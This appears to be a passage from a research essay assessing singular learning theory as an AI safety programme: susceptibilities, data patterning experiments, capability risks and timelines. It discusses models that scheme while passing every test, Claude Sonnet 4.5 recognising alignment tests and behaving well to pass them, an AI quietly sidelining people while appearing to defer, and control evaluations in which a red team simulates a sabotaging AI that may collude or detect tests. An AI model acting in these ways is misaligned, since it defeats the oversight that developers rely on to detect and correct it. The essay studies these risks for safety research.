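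The objection does not apply to measuring the LLC, which Vaintrob praises and thinks physics can justify without singularities. Murfet takes a similar view of the gap between the posterior and SGD. The LLC measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, which is meaningful whether or not SGD samples from a posterior. If the measurements keep matching changes in structure, he expects the missing proof to seem unimportant in practice. This is a reasonable defence of the LLC as an instrument, but it gives up λ's main advantage over Fisher information, its use in predicting which solution wins.

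Murfet thinks such predictions are most likely to hold for SGD when a run could end at either of two similar solutions, one simpler and the other more accurate. If the solutions are far apart, the result depends on the run's whole path across the landscape. A convincing test would therefore measure λ and the loss for two neighbouring solutions, predict which one SGD will reach, and only then train the network. It is unclear whether an honest model and a schemer would be close enough for this kind of prediction.

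## Using singular learning theory to interpret networks and choose training data

Researchers at Timaeus hope to use singular learning theory to make AI systems safer in two ways. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the first "learning to read", which means using mathematics such as this theory to work out what the parts of a trained network do. The second is "learning to write", which means choosing training data that will produce a desired internal structure. Reading could work even if λ is a poor guide to which solution SGD reaches, because it only requires measurements around an already trained network. Writing also requires training to respond to new data roughly as the Bayesian posterior would.

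### Measuring one component at a time

The LLC describes a whole network, but people interpreting a network usually want to know about its parts. The weight-refined LLC is the same quantity with only one component's weights free to move and the rest fixed at their trained values. In the two-weight model with equal inputs, moving only w1 gives an excess error proportional to u², so w1 has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does w2. The whole model's coefficient is also 1/2, half the sum of the separate coefficients, because the two weights can compensate for each other when both move. Ji and colleagues found a much weaker effect of this kind in Pythia-1B, where their joint estimate for the eight heads in the first layer was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates.

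Ji and colleagues also report that the weight-refined LLC separated the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. This is a fair test of the method, but it confirmed known roles and did not reveal any new ones.

Einar Urdshals and colleagues applied singular learning theory to Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters and connected it with compression. If many settings of the weights near the trained one are almost as good, an engineer should be able to round the weights coarsely without much harm. That could be useful to people who store and run models, but we can learn little about what a network computes from how far it can be compressed. Ji and colleagues point out that nobody checked the estimates against an independently identified mechanism, so we can't tell whether the estimates revealed one that other methods had missed.

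### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how some property of a network near its trained weights would respond to a slight change in the training data. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how much a material's magnetisation changes with the surrounding magnetic field. Researchers calculate the susceptibility of one component to one training example in four steps.

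1. They hold the other weights fixed and draw settings of the component's weights from the posterior near the trained ones. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls this neighbourhood, treated as a Bayesian learner of its own, the local Bayesian model.
2. They record the excess loss of each draw. The average shows how much freedom the component has.
3. They consider replacing a small share h of the training data with copies of the example.
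4. They work out how fast the average excess loss would change as h rises from zero, and divide by nβ.

They don't have to retrain the network or repeat the draws, because the answer equals a covariance over the draws they already have:

susceptibility = −Cov(excess loss, loss on the example − average loss)

Adding copies of an example makes settings that have a high loss on it less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high excess loss, the average excess loss falls, so the susceptibility is negative.

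Suppose the two-weight model trains on equal numbers of two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with the correct answer 1. The trained weights are then (1, 1). If only w1 moves, by an amount u, the loss on (1, 0) is u²/2 and the loss on (0, 1) stays at zero, so the excess loss is u²/4. With nβ = 10 and no pull toward the trained weights, u has a variance of 0.2 and the average excess loss is 0.05. The formula then gives these susceptibilities:

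| Component | More copies of (1, 0) | More copies of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| w2 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

If we replace a tenth of the data with copies of (1, 0), the table predicts that the average excess loss for w1 will fall by 10 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.005, to 0.045. The exact answer is about 0.0455. If we replace all the data, the prediction is zero and the exact answer is 0.025. Susceptibilities are therefore accurate for small changes in the data and can be badly wrong for large ones.

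Components with similar rows respond to the same data, which suggests they take part in the same computation. Here the opposite signs show that w1 handles the first input and w2 the second. For a language model, the table has a row for each attention head and a column for each token in its context. Researchers then use a standard matrix decomposition to find the main patterns, each pairing a group of components with a group of tokens.

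In a language model with 3 million parameters, the second strongest pattern paired repeated sequences of text with the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The pairing is inexact because, as Wang and Murfet explain, the pattern in the data contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, and the pattern in the weights contrasts the circuit with the rest of the model.

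Researchers had already found induction circuits by other means, so this was another confirmation. The "spacing fin", a structure that earlier work found in the same small model, is a better candidate for a discovery. To check their method, Wang and Murfet stunted this fin by changing the training data, and grew a similar one for delimiters.

They also compare their results with those of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many simpler features. About half of the clusters that susceptibilities produced in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a 70-million-parameter one. The matches suggest that many of the clusters are real. The unmatched half could be structure that sparse autoencoders miss, noise, or the result of differences between the two models.

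### The argument that data determine alignment

The case for the second route comes from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who argue roughly as follows.

1. Most current alignment methods work by changing the data that a model learns from.
2. The data shape the structures that form inside the model.
3. Those structures determine how the model behaves on new inputs.
4. Training can favour a simple and dangerous solution over the one that developers intended.

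They conclude that anyone who wants to align AI by choosing its data has to understand the whole chain from data to behaviour.

The claim about current methods is largely right for fine-tuning on good answers and for learning from human preferences. Some other methods suppress unwanted features while the model is running, without changing the training data. Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because the model's own actions produce much of the data it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that any theory of data and structure must deal with this. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, but calls the theory's relation to the stages of SGD training conjectural.

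Training data affect a network's internal structure but do not fully determine it. The two-weight model reached different solutions when trained on the same example, and larger networks can too.

The claim that a network's structure determines its behaviour is trivially true if "structure" means the complete list of weights. It is useful only if researchers can find a much shorter description that still predicts what the model will do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect networks often to contain ensembles of partial programs and rules of thumb instead of clean algorithms, and they say that nobody has yet clarified mathematically how internal structure relates to generalisation. If a model's honesty comes from a dozen overlapping rules of thumb, there may be no single structure that researchers could identify in the network or instil through training data.

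The claim about simplicity applies even when the training data are unambiguous, meaning that only the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. By the free energy formula, a simpler solution with slightly higher loss can still have more posterior probability if there are too few examples.

How much this matters depends on the size of the dataset and how often the two solutions disagree. Suppose the aligned solution's λ is higher by 10 and developers fine-tune on 100,000 examples. The aligned solution's average loss must then be at least 0.00115 lower for it to be more probable. If the solutions differ on only one example in 2,000, and the aligned solution's loss is one unit lower there, its average loss is only 0.0005 lower. The posterior would therefore favour the simple solution, which ignores these exceptions. With 10 million examples and the same rate of disagreement, the posterior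 would favour the aligned solution.

The danger is therefore greatest for small datasets and rare situations, which is worrying because many important moral exceptions are rare. But these values of λ are invented, and a fine-tuned model starts from its pretrained weights, not from a broad prior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also rely on the hypothesis that SGD moves between solutions during training as the posterior does when data accumulate. Their evidence is the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, which does suggest that a network can temporarily settle on a simpler solution despite its higher loss.

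It is also uncertain whether the dangerous solution would be the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values contain many edge cases, so a shortcut that works most of the time should need fewer effective parameters. They also worry about patterns that recur throughout real data. For example, a very capable AI might learn that human decisions are usually worse than its own, and quietly sideline people while appearing to defer to them. Both are plausible, but nobody has measured λ for either kind of solution.

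Even if all four claims are true, developers might still succeed by trial and error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that theory becomes necessary when people operate a technology far outside its normal conditions. Their example is nuclear power plants, which could not run safely without nuclear physics. This is a better example than steam engines, because the physics came before the plants. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that we may not be able to gain the understanding we need for safety.

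### From a wanted structure to the data

Patterning uses the table of susceptibilities in reverse. Suppose we want to reduce the average excess loss of w1 by 0.005. According to the table, we should replace about a tenth of the data with copies of (1, 0), which will also raise the excess loss of w2 by about the same amount. No small change in the mix can reduce both, because more of one example means less of the other.

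For a whole network, Wang and Murfet write this as

change in data = χ⁺ × wanted change in structure

where χ is the table of susceptibilities and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest change in the data that would produce the wanted change, according to the linear approximation. If the wanted change is impossible, it gives the data change that comes closest.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely connected with the circuit, then multiplied those tokens' loss by zero, one, two or four and retrained the model four times at each weight. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while weights above one made it form sooner. Models trained with the normal weight of one usually had one induction head and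 sometimes two, but those trained with a weight of four often had three.

This supports the claim that data shapes structure, since the experimenters changed the data and the structure changed as predicted. The result isn't very surprising, though, because many of the selected tokens were repetitions, and we would expect a model that never trains on repetitions to be bad at continuing them. The method's advantage is that it found the tokens by measuring the model.

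The other experiment is closer to the problem of scheming because two different solutions fit the training data equally well. Small transformers had to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Only the nesting rule gives correct answers on the excluded strings.

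Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, of which some had learned one rule and some the other. They looked for examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They then added two kinds of near misses, all of which both rules reject, to the training data and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have an extra pair of brackets of one kind, and closing brackets run ahead of opening ones for much of the string.

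| Training data | λ of networks that check nesting | λ of networks that count | Average accuracy on excluded strings after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Rises substantially | Hardly changes | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Falls substantially | Falls slightly | 0.497 |

When "almost nested" strings were added to the training data, all 100 networks learned to count. This is one of the more direct tests of whether λ is informative about SGD, because the experimenters used measurements around existing networks to predict which way the results would shift when they trained new ones. However, a simpler explanation is that adding these strings may just have rewarded careful counting, since a network can reject them by counting.

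The "almost equal" strings worked because they lowered λ more for nesting than for counting, although they were meant to raise it for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

Patterning eliminated the correct rule completely when used to suppress it, but raised average accuracy only to about one half when used to promote it. A developer would need promoting the correct rule to work much more reliably. A developer who knew about both rules could instead add strings like "))((" to the data. Wang and Murfet avoided this because, in the cases that matter most, nobody may be able to write examples that separate the good solution from the bad one. But they still needed networks that had learned each rule, and they used the excluded strings to tell these networks apart.

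### Patterning a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the small language model. Reward models score answers during reinforcement learning, and they often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted ones. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by testing whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in "Easy" comparisons, the two answers match in style in "Normal" ones, and the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted in "Hard" ones.

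Wang and colleagues measured how extra weight on each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the losses on these comparisons. They then calculated weights intended to lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and retrained the model. One version used three losses, and the other used fifteen, separated by subject as well as difficulty. The last column of the table shows results on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2.

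| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterned with three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterned with fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, a substantial gain that held across five random seeds, but accuracy on Easy comparisons fell by 14.0 points. The retrained model relied less on style without becoming better at judging substance, as the slightly lower Normal score also suggests. The version with fifteen losses had a better tradeoff on RM-Bench, but its score on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. It also gave 18.1% of the training pairs a negative weight, which Wang and colleagues handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

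The study's best contribution to interpretation came from investigating a failure. Some RM-Bench questions sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy comparisons for these questions, the first version's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the method had penalised long answers too crudely. They found that patterning had given very low weights to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer had beaten a short refusal. Restoring the normal weights and retraining recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the gain on Hard comparisons.

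A developer could use this kind of diagnosis in practice. The data weights also carried over to related models without new measurements, improving Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. Reweighting the data by answer length alone did much worse than patterning, so patterning did more than favor short answers.

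Other methods can achieve similar or better results. SteerRM suppresses formatting-related features while a reward model runs, which improved scores on Hard comparisons by up to 13.2 points, though on a different model. It needs no training, whereas the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on B200 chips before any retraining. Collecting more data can produce much larger gains. Wang and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained using a set of 40 million preference pairs, that scores 93.5% on Hard and 97.6% on Easy.

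Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check because they consulted it when choosing their settings. They acknowledge that the changes in loss they targeted were about as large as the losses themselves, far beyond the range where the linear approximation should hold. The theory gave them a direction in which to change the data, but only the experiment showed that such a large change would help.

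The result is weaker evidence for singular learning theory than its origin suggests. The method used neither λ nor any measurement of a particular circuit, and its central calculation is closely related to influence functions, an established data attribution method. Singular learning theory contributed a proof that the susceptibility estimates become correct in a certain limit, but Wang and colleagues say that the sampler's relation to the true posterior is not well understood theoretically.

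### Has this made a frontier model safer?

None of these results involved detecting or preventing a safety failure in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The patterned reward models are much smaller, and the failure addressed in them was a preference for long answers.

People in the programme say much the same. In 2026, Timaeus's founders joined alignment researchers from UK AISI to start Resolution, a non-profit that intends to combine theory with heavily automated research. Its launch announcement says that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a firm commitment of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The money covers several approaches to alignment, including singular learning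 theory.

Applying patterning to scheming would require a measurable target. In the bracket experiment, the researchers already had networks that followed each rule, and for the reward model they had a benchmark that varied style separately from correctness. Nobody has a similar benchmark for a schemer that passes every test. Researchers could deliberately train schemers and compare them with honest models, but they would have to assume that naturally occurring schemers have the same internal structure. Wang and colleagues expect even flattery and reward hacking (getting high scores in unintended ways) to be harder targets than style, because they are harder to separate from real quality.

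Resolution acknowledges part of this problem, saying that singular learning theory might provide the "knobs" for influencing a model's behaviour but not the right settings. The stated hope is that the settings will come from scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

### What this means for undirected research

The programme now has a theory of impact, in which researchers would measure how a model's structure depends on its data, use oversight methods to decide what to change, calculate new training data and retrain. Any of these steps might fail, but each is specific enough to test.

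In one way this strengthens the case for undirected research. Watanabe's theory began as statistics, and the physics behind susceptibilities is even older. A funder who required a theory of impact from the start would have rejected work that now has at least a possible safety use.

However, the most practical result depends mainly on a covariance calculation that statisticians already used, so a researcher trying to trace biases back to training data might have found a similar method without algebraic geometry. We are also discussing this theory because it found a possible application, so we should be careful about drawing a general lesson from it without counting the theories of training that never found one.

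The history therefore modestly supports premise 4. It gives little guidance about whether to start undirected work today, since getting from the learning coefficient to a small correction of a reward model took more than 20 years. It also matters less for decisions about singular learning theory itself. A funder considering this programme can now ask whether patterning is likely to work on a model that schemes, and no longer has to believe that following tractable questions is the surer way to useful knowledge.

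## Effects on capabilities, and whether results can come in time

A theory of training could succeed scientifically and still make the world more dangerous. Premise 5 is that the theory will come in time and will help safety more than it speeds up the development of more capable systems. If either part is false, the other four premises don't justify the work.

### Why capabilities might benefit first

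Nate Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that a science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. He expects that a detailed look inside a language model would reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks. Anyone who wants to aim the model at a different goal has to untangle that mess, but doing so also makes the model more capable, because the mess makes it inefficient and error-prone. Soares guesses that the capabilities gains come first, because a researcher will notice that part of a network does something stupid before working out where the whole network is aimed. Safety researchers would then always be behind, since someone else could use each insight to build a stronger system.

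A commenter on Hobbhahn's 2022 agenda applied the same worry to SGD, and could not see how any insight into why it works could avoid contributing directly to capabilities. In the commenter's example, someone studying training dynamics discovers that only some parts of a component matter for performance, removes the rest, makes the model larger and gets a better model. The commenter accepted that such research might still do more good than harm, but thought this would be harder to show than it is for interpretability. Hobbhahn agreed that some of the work could advance capabilities and called for caution.

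Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treats this as a problem with science in general, because deeper understanding gives people more power to do both good and harm. But he also notes that the order in which technologies arrive can matter. For example, a missile shield has a different effect if it arrives before large numbers of missiles than after. Differential progress means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

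Suppose dangerous systems are 60 months away and adequate safety methods are 72 months away, so the methods will arrive a year late. A result that saves safety researchers six months and capabilities researchers two would cut the delay to eight months. A result that saves safety researchers two months and capabilities researchers six would increase it to 16. Soares expects most early results of a science of AI to speed up capabilities more than safety.

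However, he thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without such a science. He concludes that people should stop building more powerful systems. He would support making AI a science again if there were some way to prevent a catastrophe in the meantime. He thinks most useful alignment research, including interpretability, has the same problem, so his argument is a poor reason to move safety researchers from theory to other technical work.

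### Do developers need a theory?

The usual reply is that developers have managed well without a theory of training. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that progress in capabilities had so far needed "essentially no theory". He thinks deep learning succeeded because it was, in some sense, easy. If he is right, such a theory would mostly save developers some trial and error.

Such savings may be small compared with the growth in computing. Suppose developers' computing budgets triple every year, and a new result lets them train the same model with 20% less computing. Each level of capability would arrive about two and a half months sooner. But ten separate savings like this would bring it forward by about two years, so this reply is much more convincing for one result than for a whole successful research programme.

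Simon and colleagues say that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning, which supports Murfet. But they also hope that a mature theory will give faster training and better performance from the same computing and data, and they already credit theory with hyperparameter transfer and some newer optimisers. The more their programme succeeds, the less we can rely on the claim that developers don't need theory.

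Murfet's answer depends on whether progress in capabilities will stall. If developers can reach dangerous systems without any deep new insight, theoretical research adds little to the danger. If progress stalls and only a better understanding of learning can restart it, singular learning theory might help developers design better architectures, and he would have to reconsider. Filan pointed out that it also matters whether alignment can progress without theory, which gives four cases.

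| | Capabilities need new theory | Capabilities don't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Depends on which benefits faster | Theory is most valuable |
| **Alignment doesn't need new theory** | Theory is harmful | Depends on which benefits faster |

Murfet suspects that alignment needs new theory but that further progress in capabilities does not. Capabilities have kept improving since 2024 without a general theory of training, which supports him on that point. It is much less clear that he is right about alignment. He said he would value theory less if experimental work at the large laboratories made real progress on the core problems of alignment while capabilities seemed stuck.

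He also admitted that he has no systematic way to weigh these effects. One theoretical result can suddenly explain many experiments, so he thought his answer might look foolish within six months. That possibility makes his plan to reconsider at a plateau less reassuring, because developers could already have read the relevant papers by then.

### Which results favour safety?

The balance probably differs between kinds of result.

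| Kind of result | Example | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|
| Faster optimisation | Explaining why Adam and Muon outperform SGD on language models | Toward capabilities |
| Prediction of behaviour | Forecasting that a run will produce a schemer | Toward safety, if the behaviour is harmful |
| Control of generalisation | Choosing data so that a model learns the intended rule | Toward safety, but useful for both |

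Anyone who trains large models can use faster optimisation immediately. It helps safety only indirectly, for example if some optimisers turn out to be less likely to produce schemers.

Whether better prediction helps safety or capabilities depends on what researchers predict. A theory that gave the exponents of scaling laws in advance would mainly help developers plan larger models, whereas a forecast of scheming would mostly help people who want to avoid it. Prediction could also help governments regulate AI. Simon and colleagues point out that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Soares thinks regulators cannot currently tell real solutions to alignment from fake ones, since each developer offers a different reason for confidence. If several teams could predict a model's strange failures before seeing them, regulators could at least listen to the scientific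 consensus before allowing anyone to build a stronger system.

Safety researchers want control of generalisation most, but it is valuable to everyone else too. Patterning, for example, could strengthen an induction circuit as well as suppress it. Developers could use the precise control envisaged in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* to add capabilities as well as to limit them. Nielsen adds that a perfectly obedient system could do great damage if the wrong person controlled it. Control of generalisation would therefore help more against scheming than against misuse.

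Researchers can respond by choosing questions that favour safety, as Murfet says he and his colleagues have tried to do. This seems sensible, but it conflicts with premise 4. A researcher who drops a tractable question because the answer would mostly help capabilities is no longer simply following tractable questions. Research has to be more directed the more seriously we take the capabilities objection.

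### Withholding results

Another option is to study the question but not publish the answer. In its launch announcement, Timaeus acknowledged that fundamental progress in singular learning theory could accelerate capabilities in the medium term. It told a reader who asked about publication that it does not publish by default and decides separately for each project. At the time, it judged that the projects it was prioritising posed no significant risk of this kind. Resolution, by contrast, plans to publish quickly by default, after checking whether a result could also be used for harm.

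Selective publication can work for a specific trick, such as a faster optimiser that a safety researcher finds by accident. It works less well for a theory, because outsiders can't test what they haven't read. The consensus that Soares wants regulators to consult also requires several teams to compare their predictions. And a safety result can only change how companies train the most capable models if it reaches those companies, which are also the most able to use it to improve capabilities.

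Delay has some benefit, even if others eventually find the same result. But the reviewers have to recognise a dangerous result, and Murfet's remark about looking foolish in six months suggests that this is difficult for theory.

### Is a decade too long?

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory of training to solve by about 2036. The problem closest to the debate about scheming is whether deep learning minimises some precise notion of complexity. Others concern scaling laws, hyperparameters and the definition of a feature. None is about a model's goals, so safety researchers would still have more work to do after all ten were solved.

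Forecasts of when this work must be ready vary widely. Resolution thinks that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years, and calls two to three years a short timeline for affecting frontier models. Nielsen guessed in December 2024 that superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away, though he held this view weakly and thought there was a considerable chance it would arrive earlier or later than that. AI systems that automate most AI research would presumably come before superintelligence, so the period in which this work is useful could be shorter than either forecast suggests.

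The table gives the probability that a result arrives before dangerous systems do, and shows how much that probability depends on the choice of forecast. It uses a simple model in which dangerous systems have a constant chance of arriving each year.

| Years until the chance of dangerous systems reaches 50% | Result takes 3 years | Result takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 81% | 50% |
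| 20 | 90% | 71% |

On the shortest forecast, a partial result in three years is five times as likely to come in time as a full theory in ten years, but on the longest forecast the difference is small. The timing objection is therefore very strong for people who expect dangerous systems within a few years, and only moderate for those who expect them in the 2040s. It also applies much more to a general theory than to the local theories that Simon and colleagues hope for in the near term.

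Once discovered, a theory would need more time for testing. Soares points out that we would have to trust it the first time an AI had a real opportunity to take power, a situation that no laboratory test fully reproduces. He compares the theory to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails for objects moving close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

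### AI systems as theorists

All these estimates could be too pessimistic if AI systems do the research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

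Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

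More errors are likely. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the other results may be flawed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

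Even with these caveats, AI systems might be able to contribute to a mathematical theory of training. But proving theorems is only part of developing such a theory. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real network. Even if a computer verified every line of the proof of Watanabe's free energy formula, we would still not know whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner.

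*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also provides some evidence about alignment research itself. It used AI systems to find training methods that reduce ten known failures. Giving these systems starting ideas from human researchers did not help. The 28 people in the human comparison all had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure, though researchers at the leading laboratories might have had better ideas.

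This is an impressive result for problems that researchers can already measure. The paper warns that it may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and developing a theory of scheming is much closer to that kind of research. The paper also cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experimenters checked only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so the methods may also harm other abilities.

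Resolution is betting that theory will make research easier to automate, because researchers can use both proofs and experiments to filter out false progress. In its grant announcement, it says frontier systems can now make nontrivial theoretical progress. But it does not claim that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are honest. Language models make mistakes, which are hard to catch when the work depends on judgement about which theorems to prove or which experiments to run. Resolution refers readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) for a detailed discussion of these worries.

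Soares would add that the same systems will be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. If so, automation could speed up both without giving safety any advantage.

### Do people need to understand the theory?

Simon and colleagues give three replies to the idea that AI will understand itself before we do. First, theory is already useful, so work on it can bring benefits soon. Second, an AI working alone is unlikely to solve the whole subject suddenly, and human experts will probably remain involved for a transitional period. Third, safety requires some human oversight unless we trust AI systems to police themselves, and people will be better able to provide it with a theory they can follow.

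The second reply looks weaker after OpenAI's release, although the release contains hundreds of separate results, not a unified theory. The third is more convincing. Suppose an AI system wrote a theory of training and concluded from it that its successor would be honest. If nobody could follow the theory, we would have to trust the system that wrote it, which would be a serious mistake if that system were a schemer.

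The mathematics manuscripts show that correct proofs would not be enough to avoid this problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. People may not need to follow every line of a computer-checked proof, but they do need to understand the theorem's statement, its assumptions, and how to test those assumptions on a real network.

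### Is it worth doing the work now?

One could conclude that human theorists should stop. If a theorist would need a year to prove something that an AI system could prove two years from now, the theorist's work produces the result only one year sooner. That gain shrinks as AI systems improve, and disappears if they are likely to prove it first. This is a good argument against spending several years on a difficult but clearly stated theorem about small networks, unless somebody needs the answer soon or expects to learn something else from the attempt.

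The opposite conclusion is that a good question becomes more valuable when an AI system can try to answer it in a few hours. Levine's problem about the coin game is a good example, because it specifies the network, the data and the probability to calculate. "Will this model scheme?" is a more important question, but nobody has stated it precisely enough for a proof to settle it. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that the best human researchers still have better judgement than AI systems about what is worth studying.

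This advantage may not last. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the release, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when asked about this. If AI systems can pose good questions as well as answer them, the case for human theorists depends more on checking results.

Checking results is already a bottleneck. Mint notes that reviewing hundreds of papers takes time and that researchers may struggle to verify the findings before they attract wide attention. People checking a theory of training would need to know both the mathematics and how real networks behave, which takes years to learn. That is a reason to start teaching some people now, even if AI systems later prove most of the theorems. This argument supports a smaller and more specific kind of work than premise 4 does,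 with more effort on definitions, testable assumptions and small experiments, and less on long proofs.

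## Comparison with research that has a direct route to safety

Instead of working on a theory of training, a researcher could spend the next few years on research with a planned use. Hobbhahn himself worried that other agendas might be more promising. Three kinds of research with a planned use make useful comparisons: interpretability aimed at a stated task, evaluation of models for dangerous behaviour, and changes to training data.

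### Three theories of impact

The table gives a theory of impact for each kind, with what seems to be its weakest step in bold.

| Step | Task-directed interpretability | Evaluation | Changes to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it | Build situations in which a dangerous model would misbehave | **Find out which data produce the unwanted trait** |
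| 2 | Find a method that succeeds at the task | **The model behaves there as it would in real use** | Remove or reweight those data and train the model |
| 3 | **The method also works on the real problem, in more capable models** | The results show how dangerous the model is | The trait stays absent during later training |
| 4 | Developers use the method to catch or correct a misaligned model | Developers delay, restrict or retrain a dangerous model | Developers accept the cost for their most capable models |

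The first column expands on *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which predicts that this kind of interpretability will quickly produce monitoring and control tools. An example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's existing alignment tests, run before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, to subtract a direction associated with awareness of being tested. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

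*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in late 2025, presents this as a case where an evaluation broke and interpretability researchers fixed it. But the 8% is a good estimate only if steering made the model act as it would in real use. The direction they subtracted might also have contained concepts related to misalignment. Subtracting it could then have caused some of the bad behaviour, which would make the true rate lower than 8%. Nanda's team doubts this happened but considers it important to check. The true rate could also be higher, because steering only partly solved the problem.

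The weakest step in evaluation is choosing what to measure. The tests behind the original score of 0% ran as planned but measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's replay of past conversations reduces this problem, but it cannot measure very rare failures.

Control evaluations avoid the weakest step in another way. One team builds a system of monitors and restrictions around an AI, and a second team plays a malicious AI trying to sabotage the work without getting caught, as Open Philanthropy explains in its research guide. If the second team fails, a developer has some reason to use the model without knowing whether it schemes. This works only while the second team is at least as good at sabotage as the model. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) warns that some of these systems could fail once AIs can collude without being detected or reliably tell a test from a real opportunity.

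Finding the relevant training data is easiest when the unwanted trait is a piece of knowledge. A developer who doesn't want a model to help with bioweapons can leave certain virology texts out of its training data. Removing the knowledge afterwards is much harder, and the guide cites three studies in which existing methods failed to remove it. The guide also suggests filtering the pretraining data so that a model has to write down any reasoning it needs for scheming, but nobody knows which documents teach a model to scheme.

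Even with a measurable target, changing the data can make a model worse in some respects. Patterning, for example, improved a reward model by 14 points on hard comparisons but worsened it by 14 points on easy ones. This was directed research, although the method came from singular learning theory.

### The advantages of a direct route

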